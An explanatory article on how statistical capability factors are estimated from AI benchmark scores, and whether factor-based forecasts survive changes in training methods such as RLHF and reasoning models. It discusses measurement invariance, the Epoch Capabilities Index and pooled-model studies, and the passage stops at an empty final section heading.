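# Stability of capability factors across changes in how AI models are trained

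## Benchmarks, general factors and the stages of training

A capability factor is a statistical quantity that summarises an AI model's performance across many tests. Researchers estimate such factors from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and use them mainly for prediction. Typically, a developer or regulator has a new language model's scores on some benchmarks and wants to know how the model will do on a task it hasn't been tested on.

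A single benchmark score is little help in predicting how a model will do on other tasks. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that averaged 79.8% on problems from an American mathematics competition. They argue that this average is a poor guide to how the model will do on any particular problem in the set, and that it extrapolates poorly even to other mathematics benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that results on tests before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. Factor methods try to improve prediction by pooling benchmarks. If scores on many benchmarks rise and fall together,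 whatever they have in common may also affect performance on a task outside the set.

### The score matrix and the one-factor equation

The starting point is a score matrix, a table with models as rows, benchmarks as columns and scores as entries. Here is an invented example, with scores in per cent.

| Model | Knowledge quiz | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 18 | 26 |
| B | 58 | 42 | 38 |
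| C | 68 | 62 | 56 |
| D | 82 | 78 | not tested |

The columns rise together. A correlation coefficient measures how closely, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the points for two columns lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 means they have no straight-line relation. Knowledge and mathematics correlate at 0.96 across the four models. Coding correlates with each of them at about 0.99 or more, but those correlations use only three models.

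Psychologists use the term "positive manifold" for a set of tests that all correlate positively with one another. Charles Spearman found this pattern in human mental tests in 1904 and inferred a general factor of intelligence. AI benchmarks show the same pattern. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), all 15 correlations among six widely used benchmarks are positive, though some are calculated from data on as few as five models.

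Two common methods turn such a pattern into one number per model. The simpler is the first principal component, the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models. For the knowledge and mathematics columns, once both are on a common scale, the best weights are equal, and the weighted sum captures 98% of the variation. The other 2% lies in the difference between the two columns. Researchers often use the first component of a varied set of tests to estimate the general factor, a practice that *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* describes as standard for human test batteries.

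Factor analysis is the other way, and it begins with an assumption: each model has an unobserved ability, and this ability accounts for whatever the benchmarks share. With a single factor the equation is

**score = intercept + loading × ability + residual**

Each model has a single ability value that applies to every benchmark. Each benchmark has its own intercept and loading. The intercept is the expected score of a model with zero ability, and the loading is the number of points the expected score rises for each unit of ability. The residual is a model's actual score minus its expected score.

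A close fit to the invented table gives models A to D abilities of about 0, 1, 2 and 3. In this fit, mathematics has an intercept of 20 and a loading of 20, so model B's expected score is 40. It scored 42, so its residual is 2. Coding has an intercept of 25 and a loading of 15. Model D has never taken the coding benchmark, but its other two scores put its ability at about 3, so a simple factor-based forecast of its coding score is 25 + 15 × 3 = 70. This forecast depends on the coding scores of models A, B and C, which are used to estimate the intercept and loading. For a task that no model has attempted, the forecaster would also have to guess the intercept and loading, usually by analogy with benchmarks that look similar.

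The data don't determine the zero point or unit of ability, so researchers set them by convention, often by giving ability and every benchmark the same average and spread. Each loading in a one-factor model is then the correlation between a benchmark and the factor, and ranges from −1 to 1. If the residuals are also unrelated to ability and to one another, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. Factor analysis uses this rule to estimate the unobserved loadings from the observed correlations. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied the method to 156 models and ten benchmarks and found that every loading was above 0.76 and that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance.

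### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A straight line can predict impossible scores. In the invented example, a model with an ability of 6 would have an expected mathematics score of 140%. Real score matrices are also mostly empty, because developers drop old benchmarks once their models score near the maximum and nobody runs old models on new benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which deals with both problems. The index's method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which adapts item response theory, a set of techniques from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

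The index replaces the straight line with an S-shaped curve:

**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))**

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718..., each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The curve flattens towards 100% far above that point and towards 0% far below it, so a benchmark separates models well only when their capabilities are near its difficulty. The slope corresponds to the loading in the linear equation.

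Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model at 140 on the index has an expected score of 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 has an expected score of 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

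Epoch AI sets the ECI scale by convention, stretching and shifting the raw estimates so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, scores 130 and GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, scores 150. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI explains that a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. The current index gives every model except these two a 90% credible interval, a range that contains the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model is right. The two anchor models have no interval because their values are fixed by definition, and all other intervals are relative to them.

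Ho and colleagues fitted the original version of the index to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fill about a fifth of the matrix. Epoch AI's *Overview* now lists 41 benchmarks. Models with scores on both an old benchmark and a newer one link the two, because their results show how much harder the newer one is. For this reason, the index includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Epoch fits all the values jointly, so an old model's ECI can change when new results arrive, even if nobody has retested that model.

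Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully capture what a model can do; they used one to see whether the simplest version would be informative. The residuals show some of what this number misses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images. Google's Gemini models tended to do worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and better on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things.

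### The stages of training

Neither equation has a term for how a developer trained the model. The ECI fit uses only benchmark scores, with no assumptions about computing power, release date or developer. But training has several stages, which affect a model in quite different ways.

In pretraining, a neural network learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but only continues text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a quiz question, which a base model may follow with another quiz question because quiz questions usually follow one another in its training text. Pretraining compute is the computation used in this stage,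 and post-training compute is the computation used in all later training.

The next stage is instruction tuning, in which developers train the base model further on examples of instructions and good responses so that it learns to respond in the same way. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) follows. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the sequence that many later developers followed. OpenAI's GPT-3 was first tuned on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations written by hired labellers. For another 33,000 prompts, the labellers ranked several of the model's answers, and a separate reward model was trained to predict those rankings. Finally, the language model generated answers to 31,000 prompts, and the training algorithm adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly. Labellers preferred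 the answers of the resulting InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Reinforcement learning can also work without human preferences when a program can check the answer, for example when a mathematics problem has a known solution or code must pass a set of tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and describes it as RLHF with a verification function in place of the reward model. Its own run used only about 10,000 prompts. Developers use the same idea much more heavily to build reasoning models, which they train, mostly on problems with checkable answers, to write out long reasoning before they answer.

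Distillation is more a shortcut through the other training stages than a final stage. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, "teacher" model, and the student learns to imitate the teacher's answers without going through the training that produced them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models in this way on as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it spreads abilities to other models more readily than it extends them. Developers also repeat and interleave the stages, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes leading models as going through many rounds.

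Computation at answer time affects a model's scores, although it is not part of training. A reasoning model uses more of it when it writes a longer chain of thought, the intermediate text that leads up to its answer. A row in a score matrix may therefore represent a model at a particular setting. For example, the capability estimates by Ho and colleagues include "Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64K thinking)", where 64K is the limit on reasoning text.

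### Training shifts and the population of models

A training shift is a change in training method that most leading developers adopt. Two stand out so far. The first, instruction tuning combined with RLHF, spread from about 2022, the year of the InstructGPT paper, although researchers had tuned models on public datasets rewritten as instructions in 2021. The second, the shift to reasoning models, dates from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought.

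These shifts matter to the statistics because a factor is a property of a population of models. Correlations between scores can be calculated only across several models that differ from one another, and they reflect how those particular models differ. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) describe Spearman's factor as a feature of the population sample, not a measure of any individual. They add that abilities estimated by item response theory are relative to the population used for the estimate, so they are not properly comparable between populations, even when both took the same tests. Zhou and colleagues likewise object that the factors researchers extract from AI scores depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks they include. *Quantifying construct validity in large language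 model evaluations* (2026) reports differing mean correlations between benchmarks in two earlier studies of language models, 0.56 in one and 0.73 in the other.

Human testing has the same dependence, but it matters less there because this year's test-takers are much like last year's. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) makes this contrast for item difficulty, which testers usually infer from how many people fail an item. That works for a large and mostly static population, but AI models are few and constantly changing, so difficulty estimates may go out of date too quickly to be useful.

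In the invented table, the loading of 15 for coding describes models A, B and C. Suppose that their developers used only pretraining and instruction tuning, and that D's developer added reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. This extra training may have improved D's mathematics more than its coding, in which case the coding forecast of 70, based on D's 78 in mathematics, is too high. If it helped coding just as much, the forecast stands. Real training can also affect scores unevenly. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made answers more popular with labellers but lowered scores on some reading-comprehension and translation benchmarks. They greatly reduced this loss by mixing pretraining text back in.

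Statisticians would test for measurement invariance, which means that two groups of test-takers with the same underlying ability have the same expected scores on a test. For AI, the groups are models from before and after a training shift. The test would check whether intercepts and loadings from the earlier group still hold for the later one. If they do not, forecasters also need to know how large their errors become.

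## How a change in training can break a factor-based forecast

When forecasters use factors to predict a score that a model doesn't yet have, they rely on two relationships learnt from older models. The first is how each test score depends on the underlying abilities, which the intercepts and loadings describe. The second is how those abilities correlate across models. New training can change either, but measurement invariance concerns only the first, so a forecast can go badly wrong even when invariance holds.

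### A constructed example

In this example with invented numbers, two abilities, reasoning and knowledge, correlate at 0.9 across older models. A mathematics test loads 0.9 on reasoning and 0 on knowledge, while a second task loads 0.9 on knowledge and 0 on reasoning. Researchers have run the second task on the older models but not yet on the newest ones. All abilities and scores are in standard deviations from the older models' average.

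The correlation between mathematics and the task is the product of the two loadings and the correlation between the abilities, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Since both scores have the same spread, 0.729 is also the slope of the regression line that predicts the task from mathematics. For each standard deviation a model gains in mathematics, the forecaster raises its expected score on the task by 0.729 standard deviations.

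Suppose a new training method raises reasoning by 2 standard deviations and knowledge by 0.2. Mathematics scores rise by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the regression predicts a gain of 0.729 × 1.8 = 1.31 on the task. But the task depends on knowledge, so the true gain is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the prediction is about seven times that. Both tests keep their loadings and intercepts, so invariance holds. The regression fails because older models that reasoned much better usually also knew much more, while the new models know only slightly more.

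Adding a knowledge test improves the forecast. If its loading is also 0.9, the new models gain 0.18 on it. A regression on both scores, again estimated from the older models, gives mathematics a weight of 0.296 and the knowledge test a weight of 0.595. It predicts a gain of about 0.64, still more than three times the true figure. Mathematics keeps some weight because the knowledge test measures knowledge imperfectly, and among the older models mathematics scores provided some of the missing information. Using four knowledge tests of the same quality would lower the prediction to about 0.34. With a perfect measure of knowledge, the weight on mathematics would fall to zero and the forecast would be right.

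### Five kinds of change

Some training just raises all abilities along the old factor. The old intercepts and loadings then still apply, so a forecast based on them still works.

A regression on a single test is less dependable even in this favourable case. If the new method had raised both reasoning and knowledge by 2, mathematics scores would still have risen by 1.8 and the prediction would still be 1.31, but the true gain would have been 1.8. Regression discounts part of every high score because some older models scored highly due to their residuals rather than their ability. When a whole generation improves in ability, that discount makes the prediction too low. The mathematics score alone can't show whether the true gain is 0.18 or 1.8.

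In the constructed example, the correlation between abilities changes. If every new model makes the same gains, reasoning and knowledge correlate at only 0.70 across an equal mix of old and new models. The correlation could also weaken among the new models themselves, perhaps because some developers concentrate on reasoning and others on knowledge. If it fell to 0.3 while the averages and spreads stayed the same, the old regression would still be right on average, but its typical error for individual models would grow from 0.68 to 1.08 standard deviations. Ignoring mathematics and predicting the average for every model would be more accurate, with a typical error of 1 standard deviation.

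Scores on one benchmark can also rise without any change in ability. Suppose a developer coaches its models on the mathematics test, for instance by training them on leaked questions, and this adds 1 to their mathematics scores and nothing to their reasoning. The old regression predicts a gain of 0.73 on the knowledge task, but the true gain is 0. A second mathematics test that the models were not coached on would expose the problem, because their scores on it would stay flat. That second test would not have helped with the earlier forecast of 1.31, where reasoning had actually improved.

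*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Models varied in how well they did on items with particular correct answers, such as "Yes" or "No", and the paper estimated how much this tendency contributed to each model's score. Across four benchmarks, the pattern was stronger when testers scored the option labels (A, B, C or D) than when they scored the text of the options. Like coaching, training that altered this tendency could raise or lower a benchmark score without changing how well the model reasons.

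A task may come to depend on a different ability. For instance, the older models in the example might be able to answer the task's questions only by recalling the answers, while the new ones work them out through a long search, trying and checking many possibilities. The task's loading of 0.9 then moves from knowledge to reasoning. If reasoning rises by 2 and knowledge by 0.2 as before, the true gain is now 1.8. The knowledge test used to be the best single predictor of the task, with a correlation of 0.81, but a forecaster who still relies on it will greatly underestimate the gain, predicting only 0.15.

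Finally, training may create an ability that the old tests did not measure. Suppose new models can keep a project on course for many hours, but every existing test takes only a few minutes. None of the older models had this ability, so it caused no differences among their scores and no factor represents it. A forecast of performance on long projects would leave out its effect. More data from the old tests wouldn't help, and the forecaster could measure the error only with a new test that requires the ability.

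### Levels of measurement invariance

Psychologists test invariance in steps, each of which adds a requirement to the factor equation:

- **Configural invariance:** both groups have the same factors, and the same tests depend on each factor.
- **Metric invariance:** the loadings are also equal.
- **Scalar invariance:** the intercepts are equal too, so people of equal ability have equal expected scores.
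- **Residual invariance:** the residual variances are equal as well, so actual scores scatter equally widely around the expected ones.

*Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of household water and energy saving, explains that researchers can compare relationships between variables across groups once metric invariance holds, but need scalar invariance to compare the groups' average levels of an underlying trait. The claim that reasoning models have a higher general ability than their predecessors is a comparison of averages, so it requires scalar invariance, which includes equal intercepts.

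To run the test, a researcher first fits the factor model to both groups at once, letting the loadings and intercepts differ. The researcher then forces the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts, then the residual variances, and checks after each step how much worse the model fits. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index, which has a maximum of 1. In the nudge study, the criterion for metric or scalar invariance is that this index and two others change by no more than 0.01.

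*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) gives an example of such a failure. It used language models to simulate men's and women's answers to a psychological questionnaire and compared the two groups. The fit index was 0.954 when only the factors had to match and 0.953 when the loadings also had to be equal, but it dropped to 0.932 when the intercepts did too. Requiring equal residual variances as well barely changed it, to 0.931. The loadings therefore agreed well, but simulated men and women with the same level of the trait seem to have had different expected answers to some questions.

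The next table relates the five kinds of change to these levels. It applies when the researcher has enough models in each group to estimate everything accurately and uses a separate factor for each ability the tests measure.

| Change in training | Effect on the old forecast | First level that fails |
|---|---|---|
| All abilities rise along the old factor | Forecast holds | None |
| The correlation between abilities changes | Wrong on average, or wrong for individual models | None |
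| One benchmark rises at unchanged ability | Too high | Scalar |
| A task depends on a different ability | Too high or too low | Configural, or metric if the task depended on both abilities before and after |
| A new ability appears | Leaves out the new ability's effect | None, unless some old test depends on it |

Checking for residual invariance detects some irregular versions of these changes. If half the developers coach the mathematics test and add 2 to their scores while the others add nothing, the average increase is still 1, but the residual variance rises from 0.19 to 1.19. A new ability that affects only one of the old tests would also show up as extra residual variance, because factor analysis can find a factor only if at least two tests share it.

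Whether scalar invariance appears to hold also depends on how many factors the researcher includes. In the earlier example, training raised reasoning by 2 and knowledge by 0.2. Mathematics scores rose by 1.8 and knowledge scores by 0.18. If the researcher uses equal numbers of mathematics and knowledge tests but fits only one general factor, that factor implies a rise of 0.99 on every test. The mathematics scores are then 0.81 higher than the factor implies, and the knowledge scores 0.81 lower. Scalar invariance appears to fail, although each test measures its own ability exactly as before.

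Something similar may have happened on HarmBench, a benchmark of prompts designed to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models on 398 of its items for differential item functioning, which occurs when equally able test-takers from two groups have different chances of passing an item. When they matched models on a single refusal score, the two developers' models differed on 13 items. When they matched models separately on direct requests, requests embedded in longer scenarios and requests for copyrighted text, only one item still differed.

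The requests for copyrighted text differed most from the rest. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, and much less on whether it treats a request as harmful. Across all 81 models in their data, three factors also predicted held-out answers better than the best one-factor model. But they are cautious about the drop from 13 items to one. Matching on a narrow set of items uses the items being tested, so it can hide real differences between developers, and two groups of this size give little statistical power.

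A large gap in scores can occur without any flagged items. The same study compared closed models, whose mean score was 0.776, with openly available ones, whose mean was 0.507, and found no item on which the two groups differed after matching. The gap looked like a difference in level rather than a change in what the items measured.

### Tucker's congruence coefficient

Researchers often summarise how well two sets of loadings agree with a single number, Tucker's congruence coefficient. Cyril Burt described it in 1948, although, as *semanticfa* (2026) notes, it later took Tucker's name. If x stands for a test's loading in one group and y for its loading in the other, then

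**congruence = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)**

where Σ means a sum over all the tests. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when one set of loadings is a positive multiple of the other. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.85 to 0.94 indicate fair similarity, and 0.95 or more means that the two factors are practically the same. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used the 0.95 threshold to check five factors in language models' questionnaire answers. It reported values from 0.990 to 0.994, but these compare two analyses of the same 25 models, so they say nothing about stability from one generation of models to another.

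The congruence coefficient can stay high even when one test's loading changes a great deal. For example, four tests might have loadings of (1, 1, 1, 1) among older models and (1, 1, 1, 0.3) among newer ones. The products sum to 3.3 and the squares sum to 4 and 3.09, so the congruence is 3.3 / √12.36, or 0.94. By the rule of thumb, that is close to equality. Yet if ability rises by 2, the old loadings predict a gain of 2 on the fourth test, but the true gain is 0.6. Adding stable tests makes the change even harder to detect. If nine tests keep a loading of 1 and a tenth falls to 0.3, the congruence is 0.98.

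AI benchmarks make this weakness worse because their loadings on the general factor tend to be uniformly high. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, all ten loadings were above 0.76. Any two sets of loadings between 0.76 and 1 have a congruence of at least 0.96, so they would pass the 0.95 threshold even if the tests with the highest loadings in one group had the lowest in the other.

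The coefficient also does not depend on intercepts or on the correlation between abilities. It would equal exactly 1 both for the coached mathematics test and for the training that raised reasoning by 2 and knowledge by 0.2. A test of metric invariance is more informative about loadings because it can examine each one separately, but with few models the estimates may be too imprecise to reveal a change.

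### The argument that invariance cannot be assumed

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop evaluating AI with tests made for humans and develop tests specifically for AI. They reason that psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and its loadings may not hold for other populations. They use William Meredith's 1993 definition of invariance, which requires the whole distribution of scores at a given level of a trait to be the same in two groups. If it is not, they say, either the test is flawed or the trait itself differs between the groups.

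They extend the argument to comparisons between language models, using MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. By their count it has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a plain average favours models that are good at law. Fine-tuning a model on legal questions would raise its average, but they think it absurd to call that a gain in general intelligence. They conclude that nobody can claim invariance for a benchmark like MMLU when developers have fine-tuned models to different degrees on different data. They object only to treating scores as measurements of a trait, and they accept leaderboards as a way of ranking models.

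*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) raises the same doubt about loadings. It argues that models with different architectures, training texts and fine-tuning may process the same question quite differently, and suggests using mixture models, which allow for several subpopulations instead of one uniform population.

The law example is good evidence against reading the average as general intelligence. Across the two subjects, a rise of 10 percentage points in law adds 8.5 points to the average, while the same rise in chemistry adds 1.5. The example is weaker evidence about invariance. If fine-tuning taught the model law, the legal questions may measure legal ability as well as before, and a factor model with separate abilities for law and chemistry could remain invariant. If fine-tuning taught only the exam's format or answers, scores would rise without any change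 in legal ability, and scalar invariance would fail. A forecaster who used the average to predict chemistry would be wrong in both cases, but for different reasons.

The data in the position paper don't settle the matter either, because they compare a language model with people. In a human sample of 470, the statement "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" loaded at 0.60 on open-mindedness. When Sühr and colleagues gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 100 times, the loading was 0.25. Open-mindedness therefore explained about 36% of the variance in people's answers to that statement and 6% in GPT-4's. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, also found substantially different loadings in people and language models. Neither finding shows whether two language models with different training would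 differ. Treating repeated answers from one model as a population is also disputable, as Sühr and colleagues acknowledge.

Until recently there was little direct evidence on differences between models. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, described the systematic search for differential item functioning across model families as "still nascent". *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) has since tested for it on a large scale, using answers to five benchmarks from models in five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral/Mixtral and Phi. Zheng and Yang adjusted for ability along many dimensions, then checked whether families still differed on individual questions.

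Model families still differed on some questions after Zheng and Yang adjusted for ability. To guard against chance, they split the models into two halves, with no owner (the person or organisation that published a model) in both, and repeated the analysis in each. Of the fifth of questions with the largest family differences in one half, between 31.5% and 38.5%, depending on the benchmark, were also in the top fifth in the other half, compared with the 20% expected by chance. This supports the position paper's warning, though Zheng and Yang caution that their adjustment may have missed some real differences in ability.

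The effect depended on how close two models' scores were. When the researchers rescored the models on the half of the questions with the smallest family differences, only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families switched order. Among pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other, 30.9% to 47.1% switched order on four of the five benchmarks, compared with 11.4% to 25.2% for random halves of the same length and similar composition. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the selected half reversed no more of these close pairs than random halves did. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks.

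Differences of this size would matter little to a forecaster who wants a model's approximate place in the field, but they could easily determine which of two closely matched models appears stronger. Even stable rankings don't guarantee accurate forecasts after a training shift. If every new model received the same coaching, their order would stay the same, but every forecast based on the coached test would be too high. Each family name also covers a combination of architecture, training data and training method, so Zheng and Yang's results cannot show how much of the difference comes from the method.

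## Why one factor dominates scores pooled across models

Most studies of capability factors put models of many sizes, dates and developers into one score matrix, and most find that one factor accounts for a large share of the variation. A single underlying ability would produce this result, but so would several other processes, and these explanations lead to different expectations about what happens when training changes.

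### What the pooled studies found

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) downloaded scores for 3,862 models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. They used 12 tests, nine of which they built from questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical sets of human mental tests.

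Ilić and Gignac put the general factor's share of the variance at 65.6%. In human samples, it typically accounts for 40 to 50%. They squared each test's loading on the general factor, which gives the share of that test's variance that the factor explains, and averaged the results. The squared loadings sum to 7.87 across 12 tests, for an average of 0.656.

However, one factor alone didn't reproduce the correlations well. The model Ilić and Gignac chose also has a smaller factor for knowledge and reading tests, and three extra links between pairs of especially similar tests.

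*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible factor structures using a later edition of the same leaderboard, with 4,287 models and six benchmarks. It used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify in advance which factors each question may depend on, then measure how well that structure reproduces the observed correlations. The median comparative fit index was only 0.31 when each benchmark had its own independent ability, 0.70 with a single general factor, and 0.80 with a bifactor structure, in which every question depends on the general factor and on a second factor specific to its benchmark.

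Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure, although 0.80 is well short of the usual standard of 0.95. They point out that researchers calibrated such standards on much smaller samples. They also warn that bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and that nobody has studied whether they also do this with language models.

Epoch AI measured how similarly different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73 across 15 benchmarks (Epoch's summary says 17). Benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, agreed almost as well (median 0.68) as benchmarks in the same category (median 0.79). Some of these correlations use as few as five models.

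In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) reached an apparently different result. They tested 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, which they named after skills such as general language understanding, long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. Their tasks were more varied than MMLU questions and included summarisation, dialogue and judging whether comments are toxic.

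Part of the difference comes from the method. Maimon and colleagues applied varimax rotation, which describes the same factors along new axes without changing how well they fit. The axes are chosen to give each factor high loadings on a few tasks and low loadings on the rest. This makes factors easier to name, but it splits up any general factor. The same correlations can therefore yield one dominant factor before rotation and eight separate skills afterwards.

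Maimon and colleagues also fitted their factors to 48 earlier models and used them to reconstruct the scores of 12 newer ones. The mean squared error was 0.10 for the earlier models and between 0.32 and 0.42 for the newer ones, depending on how many they held out. In a separate check that left out one model at a time, the error averaged 0.095, so leaving the newer models out of the fit probably doesn't explain their higher error. An error three to four times as large only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that newer models have moved within the existing set of skills without adding new dimensions.

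The percentage of variance captured by the first component is hard to compare across studies. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, it is 90%, but the data cover only five benchmarks and 19 models. In *BenchScope* (2026), it is 16.5% for BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. That analysis uses results on individual programming tasks, which are much noisier than averages over hundreds of tasks. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that some studies have found one factor and others three. It attributes the conflict to samples that don't meet the method's preconditions, such as having tests that cover most relevant aspects of intelligence.

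### Models from different years

Pooling models from different years can create a high correlation between skills that are unrelated within each year. The following scores are invented.

| Year | Model | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | Q | 20 | 30 |
| 1 | R | 30 | 20 |
| 1 | S | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | T | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | U | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | V | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | W | 60 | 60 |

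Within each year, the correlation is exactly 0. A model with the higher mathematics score is equally likely to have the higher or lower coding score. But the average score for both skills rises from 25 in the first year to 55 in the second. Across all eight models, each skill has a variance of 250, of which 225 comes from the difference between years and 25 from differences within a year. Only the difference between years contributes to the covariance, so the correlation is 225 / 250 = 0.90, and the first principal component captures 95% of the variation.

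The correlation depends on how much progress the sample covers. If the averages had risen by only 10 points, the variance between years would have been 25, the same as the variance within a year, and the correlation would have been 0.50.

Epoch AI describes the same effect in its own data. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete, and its results cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench, a test of comprehension of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

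*One Capability or Many?* (2026) estimated the effect of release date by removing the part of each score that it predicts and repeating the factor analysis, using 96 model configurations. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the first factor's scores. After the adjustment, the first factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this drop of 14.9 percentage points runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are compatible with no drop and with one twice as large.

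Even a clear drop wouldn't prove that the general factor is an artefact of dates. If a real common ability improved every year, adjusting for date would remove much of the variation in that ability too. Suppose a single ability accounts for 80% of the variance in each of two tests, so they correlate at 0.80. Among models from one year, the spread in ability might be half as wide, which cuts its variance to a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.2. The residual variance is still 0.2, so the correlation falls to 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.50, although both tests measure the same ability as before.

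Progress over time doesn't always follow the first component. Models usually attempt the software repairs in SWE-bench as agents, using tools over many steps. *BenchScope* found that the second component of SWE-bench scores separated 2024 agents from 2025 agents almost perfectly. It attributes the difference to a change in how agents navigate a codebase, which overall ability doesn't capture.

### Models of different sizes

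Size can have the same effect as date. If larger models do better on every test, pooling models of 1 billion and 70 billion parameters makes all the tests correlate. Among 577 models in Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated 0.54 with the number of parameters. Scores on this factor rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

Size can explain only part of their result. The general factor alone would give two tests with the average loading of 0.81 an expected correlation of 0.66. Holding size fixed would lower that to about 0.57, assuming that size affects tests only through this factor and does so linearly. Release date is also unlikely to explain most of the remaining correlation, because half of the models had been on the leaderboard for less than about five months, although some may have been released before they were listed.

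Hardy and colleagues found an even closer connection with size. After controlling for type of training and contributor, they found that a tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 1.05 units in the general factor. The factors specific to each benchmark changed by between −0.08 and 0.13, except the one for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, which rose by 0.52. Larger models had an extra advantage in knowledge, but most of the benefit of size was common to all the benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that an older study by Burnell and colleagues found three factors, the largest of which, comprehension, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

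Maimon and colleagues found that only one of their eight factors correlated noticeably with model size, and that correlation depended mainly on a single model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The open models in their sample had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Ilić and Gignac's models ranged from about 100 million to more than 80 billion, so differences in size could produce much more shared variation.

None of these results shows whether a larger network gains more of one ability or a little more of many separate ones, because the correlations would look the same in both cases.

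### Shared origins and overlapping tests

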